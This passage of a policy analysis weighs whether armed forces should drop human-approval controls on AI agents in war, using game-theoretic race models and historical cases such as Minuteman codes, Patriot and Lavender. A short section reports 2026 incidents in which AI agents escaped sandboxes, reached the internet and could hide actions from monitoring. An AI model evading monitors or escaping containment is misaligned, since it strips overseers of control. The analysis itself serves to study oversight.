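| Value of the war (v) | Gain needed if a failure costs 20% of it (k = 0.2) | Gain needed if a failure costs 40% of it (k = 0.4) |
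|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 points | 14 points |
| 10 | 3 points | 5 points |
| 20 | 2.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 100 | 2.1 points | 4.1 points |
| no upper limit | 2 points | 4 points |

The gate provides 3 points. If a failure would reduce the war's value by 20 per cent, the force should keep the gate in a war worth 1 and remove it in a war worth 20, with the decision changing at a value of 10. If a failure would reduce the war's value by 40 per cent, the force should keep the gate whatever the war is worth.

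The same formula gives the highest chance of failure worth accepting. With k at 0.2, that is 2.5 per cent in a war worth 1 and 12 per cent in a war worth 20, so officials who accept a double-digit risk in a major war are not necessarily panicking. But however high the stakes, the acceptable risk never passes 15 per cent, or 3 per cent if a single failure would lose the war outright (k = 1), because the added chance of defeat must not exceed the added chance of victory.

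The test holds g, h and H fixed, but war could change all of them. Outside harm may grow with the stakes, especially between nuclear powers. If H doubles whenever v doubles, the last term never shrinks. The gain from removal, g, probably grows too, because approvals queue up in heavy fighting. At g = 0.05, even the gate with k = 0.4 fails the test once the war is worth more than 10. The rise in g may be the greater danger to controls, since heavy fighting can raise it even when the stakes are low.

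Failures should also become more likely in war, because adversaries try to cause them. Weisiger sees a significant risk that a newly deployed military AI would have blind spots that motivated adversaries could find and exploit. If h doubled to 0.20 while the gain stayed at 3 points, the force should keep both gates whatever the stakes. Whether a control is worth keeping therefore depends largely on whether war increases the gain from speed more than the danger of failure. No one has published measurements of either for a military agent.

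In practice, controls that protect the force from its own agent, such as a rule that the agent can't disconnect its own side's radars, are more likely to pass the test. Controls that mainly protect civilians or neutrals are the least likely to pass, although killing civilians can lose a force its allies, and k includes that loss.

### What the enemy's choice changes

Work asked about an enemy that drops its controls first. Suppose both sides have similar agents and the same numbers, with v = 20 and k = 0.2. If only one side removes the control, its better chance of victory is worth 0.03 × 20 = 0.6, and its expected loss from failures is 0.10 × (4 + 1) = 0.5. If both sides remove it, their gains in the chance of victory cancel out, but each still loses 0.5 from its own agents' failures. Each cell in the table gives the force's result and then the enemy's, compared with both keeping their controls.

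| | Enemy keeps its control | Enemy removes its control |
|---|---|---|
| **Force keeps its control** | 0, 0 | −0.6, +0.1 |
| **Force removes its control** | +0.1, −0.6 | −0.5, −0.5 |

Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the enemy does, the force gains 0.1 by removing the control, and the enemy can reason the same way. Both end up at −0.5 when they could have had 0.

With k = 0.4, the expected loss from failures rises to 0.9. If the enemy keeps its control, a force gets −0.3 by removing its own and 0 by keeping it. If the enemy has already removed its control, the force gets −0.9 by removing its own and −0.6 by keeping it. The force does better by keeping the control in both cases, so there is no dilemma.

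The enemy's choice does not affect which option is better for the force in either version. If the enemy drops its controls, the force is worse off, but it gains from dropping its own only if doing so was already worthwhile. The premise that the enemy is less burdened by controls therefore supports the argument much less than its advocates suppose.

An enemy's decision to remove its controls does matter if the enemy's added speed makes the force's own speed more valuable. This happens in missile defence, because a quicker attack leaves less time to respond. If the enemy's decision raised g from 3 to 5 points, the force should then drop even the gate with k = 0.4 in a war worth 20. In campaign planning, an enemy who decides in seconds instead of hours probably changes g very little. An answer to Work would therefore have to consider each task separately.

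A force suffers the harm that enemy agents do to everyone whether or not it keeps its own controls, so that harm gives it no reason to keep them. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar point about a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people at most kinds of mental work. A catastrophe that both racers would suffer doesn't affect the point at which a racer is indifferent between going ahead and waiting. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), however, is uncertain whether a side should race even if it were sure that its opponent would. One of its concerns is that racing leaves less time for safety research at each level of capability.

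Rivals who can respond to each other over time sometimes escape the dilemma. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once either firm's AI development gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

If that risk is low enough, the firms race. If it is high, both firms racing forever is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never slows. At medium risk, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects from the other. In one example from this middle range, a leader still prefers to race, although slowing down alone would leave it only about 1.5 per cent worse off.

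In this model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their progress for a time, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival notices. This is a bad sign for restraint among militaries, because a control on an agent is often a setting in software. An enemy can't tell from a satellite photograph whether the control is switched on, and armies at war won't let each other inspect it.

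However, an army has a reason for restraint because keeping an AI agent away from its own supply network protects that network from the agent, whatever the enemy does. A careful AI company can't protect itself from its rivals in this way. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three AI companies where a catastrophe at any one destroys the stakes of all. If one company slows to the pace that would be best for the group, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls much less than it would under a rule that binds everyone.

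### When safety slows a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is a well-known formal model of the idea that rivalry erodes safety. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so more safety means a lower score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

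A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes that teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Disaster is more likely when enmity is greater and, in most cases, when there are more teams. A higher μ makes it less likely, because skill then matters more than corner-cutting. Only the effect of information is surprising. The table shows the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the model's formulas.

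| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill matters a lot, high enmity (μ = 2, e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters a lot, moderate enmity (μ = 2, e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters little, moderate enmity (μ = 0.5, e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In every row, the safest case is the one where teams know no one's capability, including their own. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, and a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. When all teams' capabilities are known to everyone, the leader cuts corners whenever the runner-up is close behind. As the spread of capabilities widens, a close runner-up becomes less likely, but the chance that every team is weak falls even faster, so sharing everything is the most dangerous option in the top two rows. In the last row,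 sharing everything is safer than each team knowing only its own capability, so more information is not always worse.

The race model leaves out the main reason a force would have for keeping a control in war, which is that it may stop an agent from losing a battle. In the model, precautions never help a team finish first. The smallest lead also guarantees victory in the race, whereas wars usually consist of many engagements in which a small advantage can easily make no difference.

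*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the smallest lead wins. It applies the model to dangerous military technologies and adds a measure of decisiveness, which is how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. In very decisive races, states take more risk when they know each other's capabilities than when they know only their own, as Armstrong and colleagues found. Less decisive races are safer when states know each other's capabilities, because a state that learns it is far behind competes less and close rivals have less to gain from cutting corners.

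If small improvements in AI agents rarely decide a war, rivals would probably be safer knowing more about each other. This inference comes from a model of how a technology is invented, and nobody has tested it on armies using one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider the case where either the loser's or the winner's failures can cause a disaster, which is closer to a war in which both sides use agents. In this case, each state invests less in safety because its own precautions remove a smaller part of the total danger. The researchers also find that a democracy takes less care when racing an autocracy that cuts corners than when racing another democracy. The rival's conduct affects the right choice here because it changes how much a state gains from a little more speed. The same would be true in the two-by-two table if the enemy's choice changed g.

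### Why commanders may drop a control worth keeping

Commanders don't know g, h or k, and they see a control's drawbacks far more clearly than its benefits. Staff can watch the vehicle drive away when an approval arrives late, but they may see nothing when a control prevents a failure. Experience can make this worse. If removing a control brings a 10 per cent chance of failure over a whole war, nine in ten forces that remove it will have no failure. Their officers will remember the faster strikes and may conclude that the control was useless, even if the risk of removing it outweighed the benefit.

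Militaries are also likely to assume the worst about the enemy. Scharre told Rodriguez that a country can count its rival's tanks and ships but can't easily tell whose drone-swarming algorithm is better without fighting. Without that information, intelligence agencies may produce alarming reports. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called VRYAN to predict an American surprise attack from signs such as blood stocks and leaders' movements. According to Scharre, KGB officers were judged on how much information they brought in, and much of it was bogus.

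Emery-Xu and colleagues blame an overestimate of Soviet strength for pushing the United States into a risky build-up during the missile race of the 1950s. They recount that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and would have hundreds as early as 1959. By 1961 American officials had learned that the Soviet Union had 4 and the United States had 40. But the American total passed 1,000 by 1965. The mistaken estimate may have started the build-up, but most of it came after officials knew the truth, so something else kept it going.

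A similar mistake about an enemy's agents would affect the result of the test. A staff that believes the enemy acts in seconds will tend to overvalue its own speed, and so overestimate g. It is less likely to ask how often the enemy's agents fail.

The person who gains from removing a control may also bear only part of the harm. Take a war worth 20 and a control with k = 0.4, which the force as a whole should keep unless removing it adds more than 4.5 points to the chance of victory. Suppose half the damage from any failure would fall on other units and on people outside the commander's responsibility. A commander who counts only the other half needs a gain of more than 2.25 points, and so will drop the control for a gain of 3 points, even though the force as a whole should keep it.

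Gan finds the same problem among AI companies, each of which counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. In a scenario with three companies, racing takes them through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, while a common rule would stretch that to 69 months. If racing at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, Gan attributes about 65 per cent of the extra risk from racing to the contest for the prize, and the rest to each company ignoring the danger to others. If the chance is 25 per cent, the contest's share falls to 44 per cent. The scenario's inputs are assumptions and other people's judgements, so the exact shares mean little. But they suggest that making decision-makers answer for all the harm would only reduce the pressure to race. The contest would remain, and in a war nobody can call it off for the sake of safety.

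Outside pressure can keep controls in place, though not always the useful ones. Redwood warns that a developer pushed by regulators, the public or poorly informed staff will choose measures that satisfy those people, whether or not the measures reduce risk. A defence ministry might keep requiring an officer's signature on every strike because legislators understand that control, but drop a protected record of the agent's inputs because few legislators have heard of it.

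Personal incentives can also favour controls. An officer who expects a court martial if an agent fails, but no penalty for a missed target, may keep a control long after its drawbacks outweigh its benefits.

### Laboratories that stopped work in 2026

AI companies have sometimes paused work even when fear of a rival would be expected to keep them going. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. At the end of that month, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

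OpenAI stopped again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This time it suspended training of its most capable models and set teams of agents to try to break out of their sandboxes. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying they found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that had allowed agents to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed training on 1 October.

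The fixes may not be complete. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found an exploit in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used it to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organizations that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

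These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work while a capable rival is close behind, but they are weak evidence about war. The September pause lasted 11 days, and no competitor was likely to gain a decisive lead in that time. OpenAI could keep selling its existing models, whereas an army can't suspend an offensive while it repairs its software. Anthropic had also recently paused some of its own work, so each company had less to lose to the other. Finally, the pauses followed actual failures. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, so its managers had evidence of the harm a missing control can do, which a commander deciding whether to keep a control that has worked will not have.

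The pauses also fit the test. Agents that escape inside a company's own systems threaten that company directly, so k was high, and 11 days of lost training probably meant a small g. We would learn more from a case in which g was large. The voluntary White House Accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September may not produce one because, as Gan points out, it commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed.

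When OpenAI resumed training after the September pause, it barred internet access. This restriction is closer to the military problem than the pause was, because a pause ends, while a restriction like this can hamper work every day. The company will be able to compare that burden with the progress of rivals that may not have the same rule. By late October the restriction was about three weeks old.

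## Checking the claim against past and present wars

OpenAI was not under attack when it restricted internet access, but armed forces have long kept, dropped and tightened safeguards that got in their way, often in the middle of a war. Four questions help compare these cases: what burden the safeguard imposed, who wanted it removed, what happened under pressure, and what followed. If high stakes lead militaries to drop controls, safeguards should have disappeared wherever defeat would have been worst.

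The public record probably makes militaries look more careless than they are. When a force drops a safeguard and people die, an inquiry or a leak usually follows, but when an officer holds fire because a rule required a second look, the decision is rarely recorded publicly. Secrecy biases the record in the other direction, since some safeguards lapsed for decades before outsiders found out. The cases therefore show some of the conditions under which militaries abandon controls, but not how often they do.

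### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never work without that order. Engineers call these demands "always" and "never". They conflict because any lock that stops an unauthorised launch might also stop an authorised one. The US military puts a lot of effort into "always". The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes an official measure of the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step needed to use a weapon. It also lists regular tests, including simulated launches of Minuteman missiles twice a year.

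In the 1960s, the United States began fitting some nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks built into the bomb itself. They became the best-known safeguard against unauthorized use. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin explains in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that their main purpose was to keep control of weapons that allies held or an enemy might capture. The Pentagon wanted nuclear weapons close to the West German border, where a Soviet invasion could overrun them within days. The locks made that deployment acceptable, so commanders gave up some freedom to fire but could keep weapons where they would otherwise have been too great a risk.

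The Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force kept in silos in the United States, had a different safeguard. Two-person crews controlled them from underground centres, and the missiles would accept a launch command only if a panel in the centre showed the right eight-digit code. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Bruce Blair (2004), a former launch officer, recounts asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about these locks in the 1960s. McNamara had thought they were essential and had personally seen to their installation. Blair told him that the Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had quietly set the code to eight zeros and that every crew knew it. The essay *How likely is a failure of nuclear deterrence* quotes McNamara as responding, "Who the hell authorized that?"

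The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's manuals. The 1973 edition has the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and its launch checklist has no step for entering a different code. A crew member just turned one switch. The Air Force's statement could be narrowly true without contradicting Blair, because no crew ever launched a Minuteman in war. The manuals are good evidence of what crews did but weaker evidence of why, and the claim that the Strategic Air Command meant to defeat the lock depends mostly on Blair's word. Bellovin thinks Blair confused the Minuteman panel with a permissive action link, but he wasn't surprised by the zeros, because the Pentagon was very worried that a malfunction would prevent a launch.

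This was a lapsed control, since the panel stayed in place but no longer stopped anyone. In 1977 the Strategic Air Command installed new panels that needed a code from outside the centre. According to the command's official history, quoted by Blair, the command wanted to save money by using fewer crews. Fewer crews meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one crew member sleep on duty. Crews had long been doing this anyway, in breach of the rule that two people must watch each other. With one person asleep, the other could not be allowed to have a working code. Bellovin gives some credit to a 1977 article by Blair on the danger of someone capturing a silo. Both may have contributed, but the official history suggests that a working lock returned largely because it allowed the command to use fewer crews.

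Presidents also loosened control on purpose. Dwight Eisenhower worried that a surprise attack might kill him or cut his communications, leaving nobody with authority to respond. Burr (2001), a collection of declassified documents, shows that in May 1957 he approved guidelines for letting top commanders use nuclear weapons without asking him, in effect waiving his control in advance. Eisenhower reviewed and narrowed the drafts himself. Commanders could act only if an attack threatened US territory or major US forces, and only until they could reach the president or a successor. He wanted only six or seven commanders to read the instructions. But the instructions didn't limit a nuclear response to nuclear attacks, so a large conventional assault in Europe could also trigger one.

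By the 1960s, the standing orders called for a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if the attack was conventional or accidental and whichever country had launched it. President Lyndon Johnson changed this in October 1968, with the agreement of the entire Joint Chiefs of Staff (Burr 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). The new orders allowed commanders to make a limited response against the country that had attacked, and required them to answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons.

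A mistaken strike would have done far more damage in 1968 than in 1957, because the Soviet Union had become able to destroy much of the United States in return. The test for removing a control weighs the damage from a failure against the value of winning, and the damage had grown at least as fast. Secrecy probably helped the flaw survive until 1968. Burr notes that even people who wrote top-secret studies on the weaknesses of nuclear command could not freely discuss the orders, so those best placed to spot the problem had little chance to raise it.

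### Submarines and gas in the Second World War

Under treaties of 1930 and 1936, a submarine generally could not sink a merchant ship until it had put the people on board in a place of safety. To do that, it had to surface, which gave up surprise and exposed it to guns and aircraft, and it had no room for the merchant ship's crew. The rule came close to banning submarine attacks on trade. The United States had gone to war in 1917 largely because German submarines sank merchant ships without warning.

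On 7 December 1941, within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the US Navy, ordered unrestricted air and submarine warfare against Japan. The historian Joel Holwitt shows in *Execute against Japan* (2009) that naval officers had been planning for it well before the attack. American submarines sank more than half of the merchant shipping that Japan lost, and the United States never restored the restrictions on submarine warfare during the war. It faced no legal penalty for this. When an international tribunal tried the German admiral Karl Dönitz at Nuremberg, the US commander in the Pacific stated that his submarines had fought the same way, and the judges did not base Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the submarine rules.

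This case fits the claim well. The safeguard greatly reduced performance, and almost all the people it protected were foreign sailors. It would have done little to protect the US Navy from itself, so nearly all the harm in the test was H, the harm to outsiders.

Poison gas is the counterexample. In the Second World War, Britain, Germany and the United States all held large stocks, and Germany had nerve agents that the Allies lacked. None of them used gas as a weapon on the battlefields of Europe, although Germany was facing total defeat by 1944. In July 1944 Winston Churchill asked his chiefs of staff to study using gas, and they advised against it. Each side feared retaliation against its cities and troops, and gas would have slowed an advancing army. Few senior officers wanted to use it anyway. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro argues in *Cooperation under Fire* (1995) that the culture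 of each armed service, including the kind of war it preferred to fight, does much to explain which limits held.

Restraint with gas had narrow limits. Nazi Germany murdered millions of people with it in camps, and Japan used chemical weapons in China, which could not retaliate in kind. The restraint between armies in Europe also depended on each side being able to recognise a gas attack. A military can't retaliate if it can't see that its enemy has removed an approval gate, so mutual deterrence is unlikely to protect controls on software.

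### The Patriot missile system in 2003

The Patriot is an air defence system whose radar tracks aircraft and missiles and classifies them as threats. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, describes its history in *Patriot Wars* (2017). The Army originally advised crews to avoid automatic mode because the software handled ambiguous situations badly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, which arrive too fast for a person to manage every step, and the Army came out of the war confident in it.

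Hawley warned of trouble in a 1992 paper but failed to persuade the people who developed the system and its training. The Army then used less experienced crews and trained them less. A rule already required "positive human control" over such systems, but in Hawley's experience this often meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls. The human check weakened in peacetime, long before the next war, mainly because the system seemed to work.

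In March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait mistook a British Tornado for a radar-homing missile and shot it down, killing both men aboard. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Other protections were missing too. The Tornado's electronic identification almost certainly had a fault. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification signal, and its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States.

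Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby, so that someone would take a second look before the system could fire. But they left the system in automatic mode, so it would fire at any track it classified as hostile as soon as a launcher returned to ready. Radar interference then produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. One of them fired, and the interceptor, with no missile to hit, homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed its pilot. A short rehearsal might well have exposed this flaw in the added control.

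The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then banned them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Permission would often come too late to stop a ballistic missile, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Paul Scharre gives the same account in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026), and thinks the loss of trust did even more harm than the shootdowns. Iraq happened not to fire any more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

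So a military accepted a very large control tax in the middle of an invasion. That was easier because few enemy missiles were coming in and many friendly aircraft were at risk. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles among some 41,000 coalition flights. It judged eight to be successes and the ninth a probable success, so the system was good at its main job. But Hawley points out that 2 of its 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft. If Iraq had been firing dozens of missiles a day at coalition bases, the Air Force might well have accepted the danger to its pilots.

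The Air Force also had the authority to restrict Patriot and an unusually strong reason to do so, because its own pilots were flying through the system's airspace. An Army commander who valued missile defence and had no aircraft to lose might have chosen differently.

The Air Force still held that authority when Hawley wrote in 2017, so the restriction outlasted the war by many years. The Army made less progress on training. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, and the Army began teaching crews to question the system's classifications. But according to Hawley, the Army had not substantially lengthened their training, and the same kinds of mistake still occurred in tests. Developing expert crews would have taken years of staff time that the Army didn't provide, whereas permission to fire could be withdrawn with one order.

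### Lavender in Gaza

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israel used software to help find targets in Gaza on a very large scale. In April 2024 the magazine +972, working with the Hebrew site Local Call, published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers who had used a system called Lavender. They said it had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. A sample check had found it right about 90 per cent of the time, and the army then approved its wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

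The army denied using AI to identify militants. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently to check that it met the requirements of international law and army rules. The army described what the rules required but did not say how long each examination took. The rules could have been as it described, and the control could still have lapsed if the checks took 20 seconds.

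The accounts of six anonymous officers can't establish how the whole army worked. Readers don't know which units the officers served in, how they came to speak to the magazine or whether their experience was typical, and outsiders can't question them. But serving officers could hardly discuss a classified system under their own names, and several of them described the same practice. We can reasonably believe that some units approved targets in about 20 seconds at some stage of the war, but not that this was the average.

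Published descriptions of Lavender's accuracy also conflict. In *Code, Command, and Conflict*, Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) write that Lavender and a related system, Gospel, make high-precision targeting possible, while Kreps mentions concerns about bias and misidentification. If the reported error rate of one in ten held for all 37,000 people, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700.

The army could have staffed longer reviews. Checking 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly a month for 20 officers working ten hours a day. Some names would need rechecking before a strike, and a thorough check might take more than ten minutes. Even so, the work would require few people for an army that had called up hundreds of thousands of reservists. The officers described constant pressure from above to produce more targets.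 That suggests the army kept reviews short because it wanted more strikes, and that the extra staff time, or control tax, was a minor consideration.

### Jamming and software updates in Ukraine

A pilot who steers a small attack drone by radio loses control of it when the enemy jams the signal, often in the last part of the flight. Human supervision by radio therefore leads to lost drones and missed targets under jamming. Ukraine and Russia have both responded with software that lets a drone finish its attack on a target the pilot has already chosen. Both have also used drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which jamming can't block. The cable keeps the pilot in control to the end, but it adds weight, limits range and can snag. A force can therefore sometimes keep supervision under jamming by accepting a shorter range.

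Ukraine also changes its software quickly. Kreps describes how developers updated Delta, which combines drone, satellite and other data for commanders, in days rather than months while units were using it in combat. This speed leaves less time for testing, which is also a safeguard, but developers could also restore a control within days if commanders asked for it.

Ukraine tightened one safeguard during the war. Its soldiers had been using the messaging app Telegram to coordinate because it was convenient. In September 2024, more than two years into the full-scale invasion, the government banned the app on state-issued devices because officials feared that Russia could use it to track movements and adjust missile strikes. The ban protected Ukraine's own forces, so the fight for national survival was a reason to impose it. It didn't cover soldiers' personal phones, which limited both the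 inconvenience and the protection.

### The US campaign against Iran

The US war with Iran, called Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. By 11 March the total was 5,500, according to an update from Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US forces in the region. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists the update among its sources. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Congress in May that the Maven Smart System and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets.

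Official accounts of the time saved are hard to interpret. In Stanley's statement, targeting times fall "from days into seconds" in one passage, and the time to synchronise targeting falls "from weeks to hours" in another. Cooper said processes that had taken hours or days now took seconds. They may have been describing different steps, but neither explained which steps the times covered. A computer can assemble a file on a building in seconds, but checking whether the building is still a barracks takes longer.

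How many people reviewed the targets isn't public. Cooper said humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, but he didn't say how many reviewers there were, how long they spent on each target or what share they rejected. CSET reports that an Army corps using Maven had done with 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003. That was a demonstration several years before the Iran war, so it can't be used to estimate staffing in 2026. It does show that more efficient targeting may leave fewer people to notice mistakes, even though software now does the work of many of the 2,000.

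On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays a Bloomberg report on the Pentagon's internal investigation and puts the number of children killed at 123. A UN-backed fact-finding mission put total deaths at more than 150 and found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The Pentagon has not released its investigation, so the account of what went wrong comes from anonymous officials.

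According to those officials, the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and US databases still listed it as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* adds that satellite images had shown walls, separate entrances and a playground for years. An analyst noticed changes as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The mistake began with people and old records, and reporting so far doesn't establish that AI chose the school as a target.

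AI may still have made the mistake harder to catch. The officials thought some staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times. Palantir, which makes Maven, said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. If both accounts are right, some staff were counting on a check that Palantir had never promised. An officer approving the strike could have looked carefully at the screen and still seen a military base, which is the weakness of late approval that Davidovic describes.

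The officials also blamed cuts in the number of people working on civilian protection, and an order from the Trump administration for an overwhelming opening assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Neither was a response to the speed of Iran's actions, and, as with Patriot, much of the weakening of controls happened before anyone fired. The United States chose when to begin, and the school had been visible in satellite images for years. Taking a day to check a fixed building would have done little military harm unless the force insisted on hitting everything at once. The argument that war makes careful review impractical is therefore weak in this case.

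After the strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed, according to a source in the same report. The tools would be a useful control if commanders act on their warnings. But they are a much smaller change than the one that followed the Patriot shootdowns, and the number of Maven users kept rising. The victims in 2003 were aircrew from the coalition's own forces, whereas those at Minab were Iranian children, and nobody who spoke for them had authority over US targeting. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare.

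### How closely the cases resemble AI agents

The Patriot missile system is the closest older case to an AI agent. It could act before a person understood the situation, and its operators misunderstood what one of their own commands would do. But it did one job and followed fixed rules, whereas an agent built on a language model can choose its own steps. The Minuteman panel resembles a software permission because nobody outside the force could see its setting, although the missile itself had no goals.

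According to public accounts, Lavender and Maven helped people select or process targets, and people ordered the strikes. Both cases are fairly good evidence of how well human approval works when people must review many machine-assisted decisions and commanders want more targets. They show little about network isolation or limits on tools. Submarine and gas warfare hardly resemble software, so they are mainly useful for showing how governments treat safeguards that protect outsiders and how retaliation can help keep a limit in place.

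Cyber weapons are closer to agents than any of these, because they act inside computers and can spread beyond their target. CNAS compares Stuxnet with NotPetya. Stuxnet, which attacked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, infected computers in 150 countries, but its designers had built in safeguards that prevented collateral damage. Russia's NotPetya, which spread from Ukraine in 2017, had no such safeguards and caused $10 billion of damage worldwide. Stuxnet's limits were part of its code, so no officer could waive them during an operation. Stuxnet shows that a working weapon can have built-in limits, but two programs with different makers and purposes are too few to prove that such limits last longer than ones an officer can waive.

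None of the older systems could look for ways around their own safeguards, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. These cases are therefore better evidence about whether people will keep a control than about whether the control will restrain an agent.

| Case | What the safeguard cost | Who wanted it gone | What happened under pressure | What followed | Likeness to AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
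| Minuteman launch codes | Risk that missiles would not launch when ordered | Strategic Air Command, by Blair's account | Lapsed, as every crew knew the code | Real codes in 1977, partly to save staff | Some: outsiders could not see the setting |
| President's sole authority over nuclear weapons | Possible failure to respond if the president was dead or out of reach | Eisenhower, within limits | Loosened in advance | Johnson narrowed the orders in 1968 | Little |
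| Submarine rules, 1941 | Surprise and the submarine's own safety | US naval planners | Dropped within hours | Never restored during the war | Little |
| Ban on gas, European battlefields | A weapon of doubtful use | Few senior officers | Kept | Held until the end of the war | Little |
| Human control of Patriot, 2003 | Missile defence, once the Air Force required permission | Nobody openly; the Army had let training weaken | Tightened after two shootdowns | Restriction still in place in 2017, training only partly improved | Strong |
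| Review of Lavender targets | Officers' time and fewer strikes | Commanders who wanted more targets, by anonymous accounts | Probably lapsed in some units | Not publicly known | Strong for approval gates |
| Pilot control of drones, Ukraine | Drones lost to jamming, or range lost to cable | Units facing jamming | Partly replaced by software, partly kept by cable | Both methods in use | Strong for remote supervision |
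| Telegram on state devices, Ukraine | Convenience | Soldiers who found it easy to use | Tightened in 2024 | Personal phones not covered | Some: a limit on software tools |
| Target review, Iran 2026 | Time before the opening assault, and staff | The administration wanted a rapid assault, by anonymous accounts | Failed at Minab; wider record not public | New checking tools, by one anonymous account | Strong for approval gates |

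## Assessing whether the adversary really fields less constrained agents

An officer who wants to remove an approval gate will often argue that the adversary's agents don't wait for approval. That argument combines four claims: that the adversary has fewer rules, that it applies fewer controls, that its agents are more capable, and that applying fewer controls gives it a military advantage. People often use evidence for one of these claims to support another.

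| Claim about the adversary | Evidence that would support it | Weaker evidence often used instead |
|---|---|---|
| It has fewer rules | Directives, manuals, leaked orders | No rules that outsiders can find |
| It applies fewer controls | Captured systems and logs, defectors, intercepted messages | Articles calling for faster decisions |
| Its agents are more capable | Tests of its models, exercises, combat performance | Tenders, patents, parades |
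| It gains an advantage from fewer controls | Results with and without the control, counting failures | One fast strike |

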